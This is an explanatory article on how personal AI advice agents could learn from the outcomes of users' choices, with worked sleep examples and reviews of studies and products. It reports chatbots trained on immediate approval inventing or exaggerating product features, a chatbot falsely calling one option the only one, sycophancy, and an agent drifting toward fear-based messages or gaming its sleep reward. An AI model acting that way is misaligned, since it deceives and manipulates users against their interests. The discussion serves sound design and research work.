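# How personal decision-support agents can learn from the outcomes of their users' choices, and the risks to autonomy

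## What it means for a personal agent to learn from outcomes

A personal decision-support agent, or personal agent, is software that advises one person on decisions or carries them out for that person. Most now run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. People bring them questions about sleep, money, work and family, and act on the answers. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised language models, cites a finding by Luettgau and colleagues that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

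An agent's advice has consequences, but the agent usually receives no information about them. An outcome here is what happens in the person's life after a choice, as opposed to what they thought of the advice. An agent learns from outcomes if it records them and uses them to adjust its later advice.

### The loop, step by step

Mara, an invented user, wants to sleep more. Her nightly sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, so if she averages seven hours, she sleeps between six and eight hours on roughly two nights in three. Her agent can read the sleep log from her watch, and it has flagged the coffee she drinks most afternoons as a possible cause of her short sleep.

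1. The agent advises. It suggests that Mara skip today's coffee, and gives the reason.
2. Mara chooses. She might skip it, drink it anyway, or switch to tea, which the agent hadn't considered.
3. Something happens. She sleeps seven hours and twenty minutes, for reasons that may or may not include the coffee.
4. The agent records the advice, the choice and the night's sleep together. (The sleep figure alone would be no use here.)
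5. The agent changes. It raises or lowers its estimate of what coffee costs her.
6. The next choice tests the change. If the new estimate is right, later nights without coffee should run longer on average, and if they don't, the estimate should come back down.

An agent that stops at step 5 collects only guesses, because one night is very weak evidence. Suppose afternoon coffee shortens Mara's sleep by an average of 30 minutes, and we compare one night after coffee with one night without. If the two nights are independent, the difference between them averages 30 minutes but has a standard deviation of 60 × √2, or about 85 minutes. Mara would then sleep longer on the night without coffee only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if coffee had no effect. An agent that rewrote its advice after every such pair would mostly be responding to random variation.

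Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, propose a whole class of agents around a loop of this kind, and they write the recording and changing steps as a single formula:

$$M_{t+1} = \text{Update}(M_t,\ O_{t+1},\ a_t,\ Y_{t+1},\ F_{t+1})$$

Here $M_t$ is the agent's memory at time $t$, $O_{t+1}$ the new observations, $a_t$ what the agent did, $Y_{t+1}$ the outcome, and $F_{t+1}$ the person's feedback, whether spoken or implied. The outcome and the feedback enter separately, so Mara's sleep and her opinion of the advice are different inputs. The formula has no separate term for her own action. That appears in a companion formula for how the person's state changes, along with the agent's action and outside influences. The agent has to infer from its observations whether she drank the coffee, which is harder than it looks because watches don't record coffee drinking.

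### Approval, behaviour and outcome

Mara's agent could learn from any of three signals. Immediate approval is a rating or reaction she gives before she knows the results, such as a thumbs-up when the suggestion arrives. Behaviour is whether she followed the advice. The outcome is how she slept. These signals can occur in any combination. For example, she may like the suggestion but ignore it, or she may complain about it, follow it anyway, and sleep no better.

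Approval is easy to collect. It arrives within seconds and takes the user one tap, which helps explain why developers rely on it so much. But there is decent evidence that it can mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI systems that sought a relationship with the user against systems that avoided one, measuring people's mood just before and after each conversation over a month. The relationship-seeking AI improved immediate mood by 2.5 percentage points more than the other kind (95% interval 1.4 to 3.7). That benefit shrank with repeated sessions and did not lead to better psychosocial health. A system that learned only from how people felt at the end of a chat would have favoured the relationship-seeking version.

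An agent that learns from approval could also easily learn to flatter, because people enjoy flattery. *Tailored to you* describes a benchmark on which Cheng and colleagues compared advice from language models with advice from crowds of people. They found the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. In a follow-up experiment, exposure to sycophantic advice reduced people's prosocial intentions.

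Behaviour is harder to fake, but it is ambiguous. Ding and colleagues open with an older adult who misses a dose of medication. The person may have forgotten, be confused, be suffering side effects, or be refusing on purpose, and each of these calls for a different response. Behaviour is also ambiguous when people follow advice. If Mara skips her coffee, the agent learns that it can get her to skip coffee, but only the sleep record offers evidence of whether she should.

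Outcomes arrive late and are noisy, as the arithmetic above suggests, and somebody has to decide which ones count (Mara may also care about the chat with a colleague that goes with the coffee). Of the three signals, though, only outcomes could show that advice Mara liked and followed was wrong.

### Where the learning goes

An update, meaning a lasting change to the agent, can go into its memory, its written instructions or its model weights.

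Memory would hold entries such as "coffee at 15:30, slept 6 h 10 min", plus whatever the agent has inferred from them. Together these make up the agent's user model. Mara can read the entry and correct it if the coffee was decaf. But an entry is useful only if the agent retrieves it at the right moment, and a false entry looks the same as a true one. A reviewer for Android Authority asked Google's health coach whether two supplements were fine to take together before bed. The question was a one-off, but the coach seemed to treat anything the reviewer had mentioned once as a permanent part of the routine.

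Instructions are standing text that the model reads before it answers, such as "do not suggest coffee after noon". OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes custom instructions, which the user writes as direct guidance, from memory, which can develop across conversations. An agent could also write instructions for itself. But the coffee rule records a conclusion without the evidence for it, so a few months later nobody can tell whether it was based on forty nights or two.

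Model weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output, and training changes them. Learning stored in the weights can shape any answer without retrieval, but nobody can inspect them to find a particular fact, such as how the user takes their coffee. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) argues for learning in the weights despite this drawback. Branwen dismisses existing memory features as snippets of simple facts and complains that time spent correcting a frozen model is wasted because the correction never reaches the weights. Extra instructions use up the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) and sometimes backfire. Branwen proposes dynamic evaluation, an older technique in which the model keeps training on each new piece of text as the person uses it. By Branwen's rule of thumb, this takes over three times as much computing as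 ordinary use, since the learning step adds about twice the computing needed to produce an answer.

Ding and colleagues think memory updates or small add-on modules, which leave most of the model unchanged, are enough. They also distinguish where an agent stores what it learns from what the learning is about. Mara's agent might learn new facts about her life. It might learn to interpret her data better, since her watch may count an hour of reading in bed as sleep. It might learn to predict more accurately how coffee affects her. It might also learn how to influence her, for example that she takes suggestions well on Sunday evening and badly at three in the afternoon.

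So far, the agent has learned about Mara only from Mara. A company with millions of users can also learn from all of them at once. OpenAI's settings separate the two kinds of learning. Memory personalises one account, while "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models. A wrong entry in Mara's memory leads to bad advice for her, but a wrong lesson in a shared model also affects people whose experiences played no part in it.

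An agent that learns from one person alone has little data. Ding and colleagues consider training a personal model from scratch inappropriate for most users, and would start from what holds for a population and then adapt a few components to the individual. In statistics, using other people's results to improve one person's estimate is called pooling. For Mara, the agent would base its first estimate on caffeine research and then adjust it based on how she sleeps.

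### What people have proposed

Two of the three main proposals share a name but have little else in common. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (January 2026), a self-described rough research note on "angels-on-the-shoulder", describes several tools that help people make decisions they would endorse. Its "guardian angel" is a program that runs on top of a person's mail, chat and documents. When the person seems about to do something rash or out of line with their stated values, it shows a short summary of the risk, a few questions and some alternatives. The aim is to help the person make a choice they will endorse later rather than act on impulse. For a related tool, a content recommender, Forethought suggests asking users a few days later what was worth their time. In another sketch, a coach designs experiments with the user.

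A hindsight rating is one a person gives a few days after the advice, once they have seen how things turned out. It is better than an immediate thumbs-up, but it is still a judgement and can be wrong. If Mara already believes that coffee ruins her sleep, she may rate the advice to skip it highly even if her sleep didn't change that week. Forethought also cautions that people may struggle to tell in retrospect what was useful to them, and that builders may face a chicken-and-egg problem, because they need lots of data on long-term preferences to make a good system and need a good system to collect that data.

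Branwen's guardian angel is a language model that imitates one particular person, so that it can act as they would, only faster and with more care. It learns from the person's writings, their corrections, and their answers to questions that the model selects for being informative. The person has the last word on what counts as good. Learning is quick because every error is corrected with the right answer, but what the model learns is what the person thinks. If Mara is convinced that coffee has no effect on her, a faithful imitation of her would reproduce that belief, and nothing in the training signal would correct either of them. The underlying model may well have learned the research on caffeine, and Branwen does want output better than the person's own, but that improvement wouldn't come from how Mara actually slept. In summer 2026 Branwen was exploring a first prototype, using a personal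 archive of about a gigabyte of text.

Of the three, *Combodied Agents*, from August 2026, comes closest to the loop set out above. A dedicated part of the agent's memory links each reminder or recommendation to whether the person accepted it and whether it helped or harmed them. Building on this memory, a Personal World Model predicts a range of possible futures for that person under different actions, including doing nothing. A separate policy then chooses only from actions that meet limits on consent, safety and reversibility. Ding and colleagues describe the Personal World Model as an organising idea rather than a single working estimator, and say that each use of it would need its own validation. Nobody has yet shown that an agent built on this framework gives better advice.

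### What assistants and health coaches learn from in 2026

Commercial assistants learn a good deal about their users. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a new version of a background process that reviews many conversations and keeps a running summary current, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement, lists three tests that the company applies: whether the system carries facts forward, respects stated preferences and stays up to date. None of these tests measures whether the user's choices turned out well, so an assistant could pass all three after planning a trip that the traveller hated.

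Health coaches come closer to learning from outcomes, because the devices they work with measure some. Google's Health Coach combines stated goals, logs of meals and workouts, and data from a Fitbit or Pixel Watch, and it automatically saves what the user shares to tailor later guidance. After a workout, the user can rate how hard it was, and the rating feeds into future recommendations. WHOOP, which sells a wearable tracker, stores routines, coaching preferences, upcoming events, health history and mood in a memory that the user can edit. *Introducing the new personal health coach powered by Gemini*, Google's pitch to organisations that would offer the coach to their members or employees, goes further than these features and promises that the coach "learns from progress" and connects people's actions to results.

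A coach that notices a bad night and proposes an easier workout is responding to Mara's state. To learn from the outcome, it would have to check whether easier workouts after bad nights had left her better off, and stop proposing them if they hadn't. None of these companies describes its product as doing that. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* gives "Do I get better sleep after exercising?", which is nearly Mara's question, as an example of a question that only sounds simple. Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey: tool-using agents don't track how people respond to interventions, memory assistants lack a structured history of them, and health agents lack causal models of what their advice does. They are arguing for a new kind of agent, so they have a reason to find gaps in existing ones, but the companies' own accounts give little reason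 to disagree. In consumer products, then, steps 1 to 4 of the loop exist in pieces. Steps 5 and 6, in which the agent uses the measured result to revise its advice and a later choice tests the revision, are still a proposal.

### The same loop can serve autonomy or weaken it

Autonomy is a person's ability to make decisions based on values and reasons they would endorse on reflection. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

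Suppose Mara's agent runs the loop for a couple of months and then tells her that afternoon coffee seems to shorten her sleep by roughly half an hour, though the estimate is uncertain. She thinks it over and keeps the coffee on Thursdays, because that is when she sees her friend. The decision is still hers, and she has made it with better information. But the same log may also show that Mara reliably skips coffee when the message arrives ten minutes before her break, mentions her father's heart attack and leaves out the uncertainty. If the agent's reward (the number that its training pushes up) increases when she follows its advice, the agent will drift towards that message even if nobody designed it to.

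Rewarding sleep instead of obedience can still reinforce frightening messages. If such a message gets Mara to skip coffee, and she sleeps more as a result, the message also scores well on the outcome. The sleep log provides no way to distinguish it from the other message.

The proposals all address some version of this danger. Forethought warns of "fallen angels", which resemble the tools it proposes but constrain or manipulate people's choices. Ding and colleagues keep the limits on action outside the predictive model, so that a high predicted benefit never counts as permission to act. Branwen wants any influence the agent has on a person to derive from that person. This is a good principle but awkward to apply here, because Mara herself asked for more sleep.

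## Choosing which outcomes to learn from and when to measure them

Mara asked for more sleep. To learn from her choices, her agent needs a result it can record after each one and compare with the last. *Echo* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from use, says that such agents lack an automatic oracle, because outside a test environment no program can check whether an action achieved what the person really wanted. When Mara skips her coffee, her watch logs a night of sleep and she feels better or worse the next day, but nothing in the record marks the choice as a success. The agent must therefore use some other signal as a measure of success, and the choice of signal will largely determine what it comes to recommend.

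### Five candidate signals

The main outcomes an agent could learn from are immediate approval, a hindsight rating, sensor data, progress towards a goal the person has stated, and regret. The entries below are rough judgements for Mara's case.

| Signal | Mara's version | Delay | Noise | Burden on her | Easy way to raise the score without helping her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Thumbs-up for the suggestion | Seconds | Low | One tap | Promise more than the advice can deliver |
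| Hindsight rating | "Was skipping coffee worth it?", a few days later | Days | Moderate, from memory and luck | A question or two a week | Remind her of the good nights just before asking |
| Sensor data | Minutes asleep, from her watch | One night | High from night to night | Almost none | Send her to bed early to lie still |
| Progress on a stated goal | Mornings when she feels rested | Weeks | High, because many things affect it | A short diary | Talk her into an easier goal |
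| Regret | Whether she would take the decision back | Days to years | High | One question, sometimes an unpleasant one | Keep better alternatives out of sight |

Noise is the easiest of these problems to fix, because averaging reduces it. Mara's nightly standard deviation is 60 minutes, so a 14-night average has a standard error of about 16 minutes, and a 100-night average has a standard error of 6 minutes. Averaging does not reduce a consistent error. If her watch counts half an hour of reading in bed as sleep every night, the 100-night average is still half an hour too high. Immediate approval has a worse form of the same defect. It looks precise because it varies little, but it measures how much Mara liked the suggestion. She may even approve of a conversation that leaves her less in charge of the decision.

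Delay is harder to deal with, because by the time a result arrives the agent has given more advice. *Synergy* (2026), which describes a general-purpose agent, has a second model read a short window of later messages and infer from them how an earlier action worked out. That model also reports how confident it is, and an uncertain inference changes the agent less. In its simplest form, an update of this kind is

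$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\, c\,(r - Q)$$

where $Q$ is the stored value of doing the same thing again, $r$ the inferred reward, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $c$ the confidence, between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a fully confident inference moves $Q$ a fifth of the way towards $r$, and an inference with a confidence of 0.25 moves it a twentieth. This would suit Mara's agent better than treating each passing remark as a verdict. But the window has to fit the outcome. If it covers ten messages, and Mara sends ten messages about a spreadsheet before dinner, it closes before she has gone to bed.

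### Why immediate ratings reward rosy advice

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the rating depends partly on how well they expect it to work. When Mara gives a thumbs-up to "skip the coffee", she is partly predicting how she will sleep. An agent can raise her rating by giving better advice or by making her more hopeful about the same advice, and the second is often easier.

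In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this forecast can make RLHF produce misleading advice. They treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows raters what happened next before they give a rating.

To state the difference exactly, they start from what the advice is worth to the person after the conversation ends at time $k$:

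$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ what the person does, $\theta$ their preferences, $N$ the number of later steps that count, and $\gamma$ a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later results less weight. Write $EU(s_k, z_k; \theta)$ for the utility to expect if the world is in state $s_k$ and the person leaves the conversation in state of mind $z_k$. The two values are then

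$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(\cdot \mid z_k)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k; \theta)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P(\cdot \mid w_k)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k; \theta)\right]$$

The formulas differ only in which beliefs about the world they use. Foresight value uses the person's own belief $b$, which depends on $z_k$ and therefore on what the agent has just told them. Hindsight value uses the belief $P$ of a separate world model, which predicts consequences from its own information $w_k$. The agent gains nothing by distorting the conversation if a developer leaves it out of $w_k$. Both expectations still include the person's state of mind, because what people believe affects what they do.

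Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and one listing doesn't give the resolution. The real chance that the set is 8K is 20%, and a suitable set is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot says that the resolution is unknown, the shopper expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from buying the set and doesn't buy it. If the chatbot claims that the set is 8K and the shopper becomes 95% sure, the expected value rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The shopper buys the set and rates the conversation highly, although the expected hindsight value of the purchase, given the real 20% chance, is still −0.6.

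Liang and colleagues also work out how long a rater would need to watch. If the rater sees $N$ steps of what follows, the part they haven't seen can alter the comparison between two agents by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst rewards possible in one step. With a discount of 0.9 a day, the unseen part could account for up to 90% of the largest possible difference if the rater sees only the first day, 43% after a further week and 4% after 30 days. For someone who cares more about the distant future, with a discount of 0.99, it would still be 73% after 30 days. So the right wait depends on the decision as well as on how patient the person is: a few weeks may be enough for coffee, but hardly for a career.

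### What hindsight training changed

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the chatbot could see a price and eight features for each of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. Buying an unsuitable option scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

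In training, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played every customer and simulated what happened after the purchase. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons and used them to tune two much smaller models. When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings in the shopping task, the simulated customers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility fell to −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility 0.18. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to invent or exaggerate good features and leave out bad ones. In one test it recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest 8K set, though its listing didn't specify the resolution. The chatbot trained on later ratings recommended the cheapest set listed as 8K, which was $1,438.

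The simulation didn't have to be very good, since utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model simulated the outcomes itself. This fits the theory that an inaccurate world model does less damage than one the chatbot can influence.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one shopping scenario, with a requirement such as 8K resolution. Half interacted with an approval-trained version of Llama-3-8B and half with a hindsight-trained one. Participants chose from preset questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it, with a return counted as regret.

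| Measure | Approval-trained model | Hindsight-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The 0.05 difference in immediate ratings is about a third of its standard error, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either model. It would also have had trouble spotting individual bad conversations, because immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility among people who used the approval-trained model.

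This is good evidence that people rate misleading advice highly when they can't check it, but weaker evidence that hindsight ratings would work for a personal agent. The purchases were hypothetical, so nobody lived with the television they chose, and the median participant finished in just under five minutes. "Hindsight" meant reading whether the item met a requirement, a fact that was fixed from the start and didn't depend on luck. Liang and colleagues also checked their simulated customers against real people. The simulation agreed with the majority preference in all ten scenarios they tried, but these came from the same simple shop.

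They also report a failure that shows a limit of using regret as a signal. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a suitable model at $950 and falsely said it was the only one, when another cost $770. The scoring rule gave the customer 770/950, or about 0.81, instead of 1. But a buyer who learns only about the item they bought has no reason to regret the purchase. Similarly, Mara could be content with an agent that fixed her coffee habit but never mentioned that her bedroom was too warm.

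### How the time of asking changes the answer

Mara's sleep, unlike a television's resolution, varies a lot by chance. This makes hindsight ratings prone to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when they made it. Even if coffee shortens her sleep by 30 minutes on average, she would sleep longer on one night with coffee than on another without it about 36% of the time, so an agent that relied on her verdict would often withdraw sound advice. If she compares the averages of 14 nights of each kind, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about 9%.

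Bad advice can also turn out well by luck. An agent might send users to job interviews by a route that saves 20 minutes but has a one-in-ten chance of a missed connection. Nine users out of ten would arrive early and praise the advice, though few people would knowingly take that risk of missing an interview to save 20 minutes. More ratings wouldn't help unless the agent gave the rare failures their proper weight.

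Hindsight bias is the tendency to feel, once a result is known, that it was predictable. If Mara sleeps well for a week, she may be sure that she always suspected the coffee, and if she sleeps badly, she may remember having doubted the whole idea. To know what she expected, the agent has to ask beforehand and keep the answer. Later, it can ask her how things turned out and whether, given what she wrote down on Monday, she would decide the same way again. The first answer helps the agent learn about coffee, and the second helps it judge the decision, even if it went wrong by chance.

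Ratings also drift because people get used to things. Suppose giving up afternoon coffee makes Mara's days two points worse in the first week, on a scale of ten, and one point worse in the second. After that she has adapted, and each day is half a point better than before. The change would look bad if she rated her day on day four and good if she rated it on day 21. Neither rating is enough to judge the change, because she loses 21 points in total over the first two weeks and needs another six weeks, at half a point a day, to make up the loss. The change is worth making if she keeps it up for a year, but not if she expects to return to her old routine next month.

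The agent should therefore decide in advance when to ask for a rating, based on how long the effect takes to settle. If it can choose the moment later, it can wait until the user is having a good morning. It may also influence the rating in other ways. The formal result on hindsight doesn't cover these problems, because it assumes that raters judge what they have seen by stable preferences, with at most random error.

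### When people follow the advice and feel no better

People may follow advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 UK residents. Participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a personal problem with health, careers or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for specific, actionable advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies.

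Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. An agent rewarded for compliance would have counted these results as a success.

The results for well-being were different. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, sleep, work and social life, into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice did slightly worse on this score than the control group, by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the estimated difference had shrunk to 0.02, and its interval included zero.

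A hindsight rating alone would not have shown this. At follow-up, participants were asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" and answered on a five-point scale. Among people advised on a personal problem, those who had followed the advice scored about one point higher than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the control group, so it isn't good evidence that the advice itself helped. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or that some participants reported what they thought the researchers expected.

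Access to personal details raised the share of people who followed the model's advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Personalized advice also led to slightly better well-being at follow-up than advice without those details, but no better than talking about hobbies. The effect on compliance could well be larger for a personal agent with months of memory.

The control group also talked to an AI, so the trial didn't compare personal advice with no conversation. It relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and it tested one conversation with a single model. The combined score may also have been too broad, since someone who wanted help with a job application could have written a much better one without any visible change across ten questionnaires.

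In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result with Flourish, an app whose chatbot checks in on users' moods and suggests exercises such as journaling or paying someone a compliment. They assigned 486 students at three US institutions either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. At week six, the app group reported more positive emotion, with a standardised difference of 0.33. If scores are normally distributed, a random student from the app group would score higher than a random student from the waiting list about 59% of the time. The app group also reported a greater fall in loneliness and a greater sense of belonging. The app had no significant effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress.

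The two trials can't be compared directly, because Flourish is a purpose-built app that students used for weeks, while the UK participants had one conversation with a general model. But the control groups probably account for part of the difference in results. Students on the waiting list received nothing new, so Cachia and colleagues can't rule out that some of the benefit came from feeling supported or from knowing what the study hoped to find. (Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.) The UK design removes much of that benefit from the comparison, because its control group also had a friendly conversation.

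The choice of outcome also matters. Flourish increased positive emotion but had no detectable effect on anxiety. Cachia and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, which limits their freedom to pick the favorable result afterwards. A personal agent with a dozen measures of Mara's life could pick whichever one improved. If its advice did nothing, and each of 12 independent measures had a 5% chance of showing an effect by accident, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did.

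### Letting the user's goal choose the measures

An agent can narrow the choice of outcomes by starting from what the person wants. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. It contrasts "human prejudgement", where someone approves an action before seeing what it does, with "grounded rewards", which measure the action's effects. It argues that prejudgement limits an agent because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. A person's report can count as grounded if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted or how tired they felt after exercise. Mara's report that she woke up exhausted would therefore count, unlike her thumbs-up the afternoon before.

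An agent connected to someone's devices has far more signals than it can use. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal. The function might use heart rate, sleep duration and steps for "improve my fitness", and exam results for "help me learn Spanish". The agent spends most of its time optimising these signals. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback is used to adjust the reward function and correct its choice of signals.

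Suppose Mara says "help me sleep more" and the agent's reward function returns minutes asleep. Before the agent intervenes, she spends 450 minutes in bed and sleeps for 420 of them. The agent persuades her to go to bed an hour and a half earlier, and she then spends 540 minutes in bed and sleeps for 440, in broken stretches. The reward rises because she sleeps 20 minutes longer, even though her evenings are shorter and her morning alertness has dropped from 6 to 5 out of 10.

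Adding more measures helps to some extent. *Sleep Modulation* (2025), which concerns systems that stimulate people while they sleep, suggests combining objective measures such as sleep efficiency (the share of time in bed spent asleep) with people's own accounts of how well they function during the day. Mara's efficiency fell from 93% to 81%, so this reward would register that something had gone wrong. But someone still has to choose the weights. Take the simplest version, with two measures:

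$$R = w\,\frac{\Delta\text{minutes}}{60} + (1-w)\,\frac{\Delta\text{alertness}}{2}$$

Each change is expressed in units of that outcome's normal daily variation, which is 60 minutes for sleep and an assumed two points for alertness. The early bedtime gains a third of a unit on sleep and loses half a unit on alertness. At equal weights, $R$ is −0.08, and the agent should drop the idea. If the weight on sleep, $w$, is 0.7, $R$ is +0.08, and the agent should continue with it. The recommendation changes at $w = 0.6$, and Mara is very unlikely to have an opinion on whether her weight is above or below that.

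Silver and Sutton would answer that Mara's dissatisfaction will correct the weights over time. They say this kind of trial and error can often repair a bad reward function, though they concede that it isn't guaranteed to. Whether it does also depends on when and how the system asks about satisfaction. If it asks during the conversation, the shopping study suggests that it will reward optimism. If it asks weeks later, it still faces the problem from the UK trial, where people who followed advice reported feeling better for it whatever the advice was about. Each correction also comes only after Mara has lived with the mistake, which is tolerable for a bedtime but might not be for a resignation letter. Their essay sketches the approach without testing it on anyone.

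### A procedure for agreeing on the measures

A guard measure avoids some of the trouble with weights. It is a second quantity that the agent doesn't try to raise but must not let fall past an agreed limit. If morning alertness is the guard and it falls past the limit, no amount of extra sleep can justify the early bedtime. Mara still has to choose the limit, but she can make a judgement like "stop if I feel a full point worse".

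Mara should be able to read and change the agreement. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes a system that keeps the sleep goals, the data the agent reviews and the rules for its reminders in a readable file, which researchers can edit without rewriting the software. The system has so far run only on data from the paper's first author, and it is not yet known whether the reminders improve sleep. A short, five-step conversation could produce Mara's file.

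1. Mara names the goal in her own words. The agent asks what the extra sleep is for, and she says that she wants to stop feeling wrecked in the mornings. This matters because it makes minutes asleep a means, which she can give up if it stops serving the end.

2. They choose one main measure and define it tightly. Here it is average minutes asleep according to her watch, on nights before workdays, leaving out nights away from home. Alertness is closer to her goal, but she will know whether she drank the coffee, and her beliefs about it could colour her ratings. They affect the watch's count less directly.

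3. They choose a guard measure and a limit. At ten each workday morning, Mara rates her alertness from 0 to 10. If her average over ten workdays falls more than a point below her average for the ten before the change, the agent stops recommending the change and tells her why. With a daily standard deviation of two points and independent days, chance alone would trigger this about 13% of the time. A limit of half a point would catch smaller harms but give a false alarm about 29% of the time.

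4. Both write down what they expect. The agent predicts a gain of 30 minutes and Mara predicts 10. She also decides that she wouldn't give up her coffee for less than 15. Setting that figure now prevents either of them from adjusting it to fit the result.

5. They set a review date, six weeks away, which leaves time for the first unpleasant days to pass. Until then the agent may not change the measures, while Mara can stop whenever she likes. At the review, she sees the main measure, the guard measure and both predictions before the agent offers any interpretation. If sleep has improved by at least 15 minutes and the guard has held, she decides whether the gain is worth the coffee. If sleep has improved but her mornings haven't, she has reason to change the main measure before the agent learns anything more from it.

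## Testing whether the advice caused the outcome

Suppose Mara skips her afternoon coffee for six weeks and her average sleep rises by 25 minutes. That is more than the 15 minutes she asked for, but a stressful project may have ended in the same weeks, or she may have been sleeping unusually badly before she started. To attribute the change to skipping coffee, the agent would need to know how long she would have slept on those nights if she had drunk it. Nobody can observe that, so the agent has to estimate it from other nights, and the estimate is fair only if those nights were otherwise similar.

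### Why a log of choices and results misleads

A confounder is something that influences both the choice and the result. Suppose that coffee has no effect on Mara's sleep, but half her workdays are busy, and she sleeps six and a half hours after a busy day and seven and a half after a calm one. She has coffee on 80% of busy days and 20% of calm days. She then averages 402 minutes of sleep after days with coffee and 438 after days without it, so coffee appears to shorten her sleep by 36 minutes. A longer log would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. The agent could remove the gap by comparing busy days only with other busy days, but it would need data on which days were busy.

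An outcome can also lead to the choice that appears to have caused it. In *TummyTrials*, a study of an app for finding food triggers, Karkar, Schroeder and colleagues (2017) point out that someone who sleeps poorly for a reason other than caffeine, such as stress, may drink more caffeine because they are tired.

Brown, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights*, encountered confounding with a tool that overlays people's own notes on their watch readings. Seven students tagged 269 events in four weeks. One student's chart showed the largest drops in stress on Thursday afternoons, which the student pointed out was when the week's meetings ended. Without that explanation, an agent might have recommended whatever else the student did on Thursday afternoons.

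Gaps in the log can mislead the agent in a similar way if they depend on the result. Suppose again that coffee does nothing and that Mara drinks it on half her days, but she records it the next morning. After a worse night than usual, she looks for a reason and remembers the coffee 90% of the time, compared with 50% after a better night. If the agent treats a missing entry as a day without coffee, coffee will appear to reduce her sleep by 21 minutes. One of Karkar and colleagues' participants failed to report his stomach symptoms on five days, two of them while his phone was being repaired and two during a weekend trip. The repair was probably unrelated to his symptoms, but the trip might not have been. The agent can prevent some of this bias by asking at a fixed time each day and recording "no coffee" separately from a missing answer.

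Then there is regression to the mean. People tend to ask for help when things are unusually bad, and unusually bad nights tend to give way to ordinary ones. If $\mu$ is Mara's normal sleep, $d$ the shortfall on the night that made her ask, and $\rho$ the correlation between one night and the next, the improvement to expect without any help is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{t+1} - Y_t \mid Y_t = \mu - d\right] = (1-\rho)\,d$$

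Suppose she asks for advice after a night 90 minutes below her norm. The next night will be 90 minutes better on average if nights are independent ($\rho = 0$), and 63 minutes better if the correlation is 0.3. In the independent case, with her standard deviation of 60 minutes, the next night will be better than the bad one about 93% of the time, so even advice that has no effect would usually appear to work.

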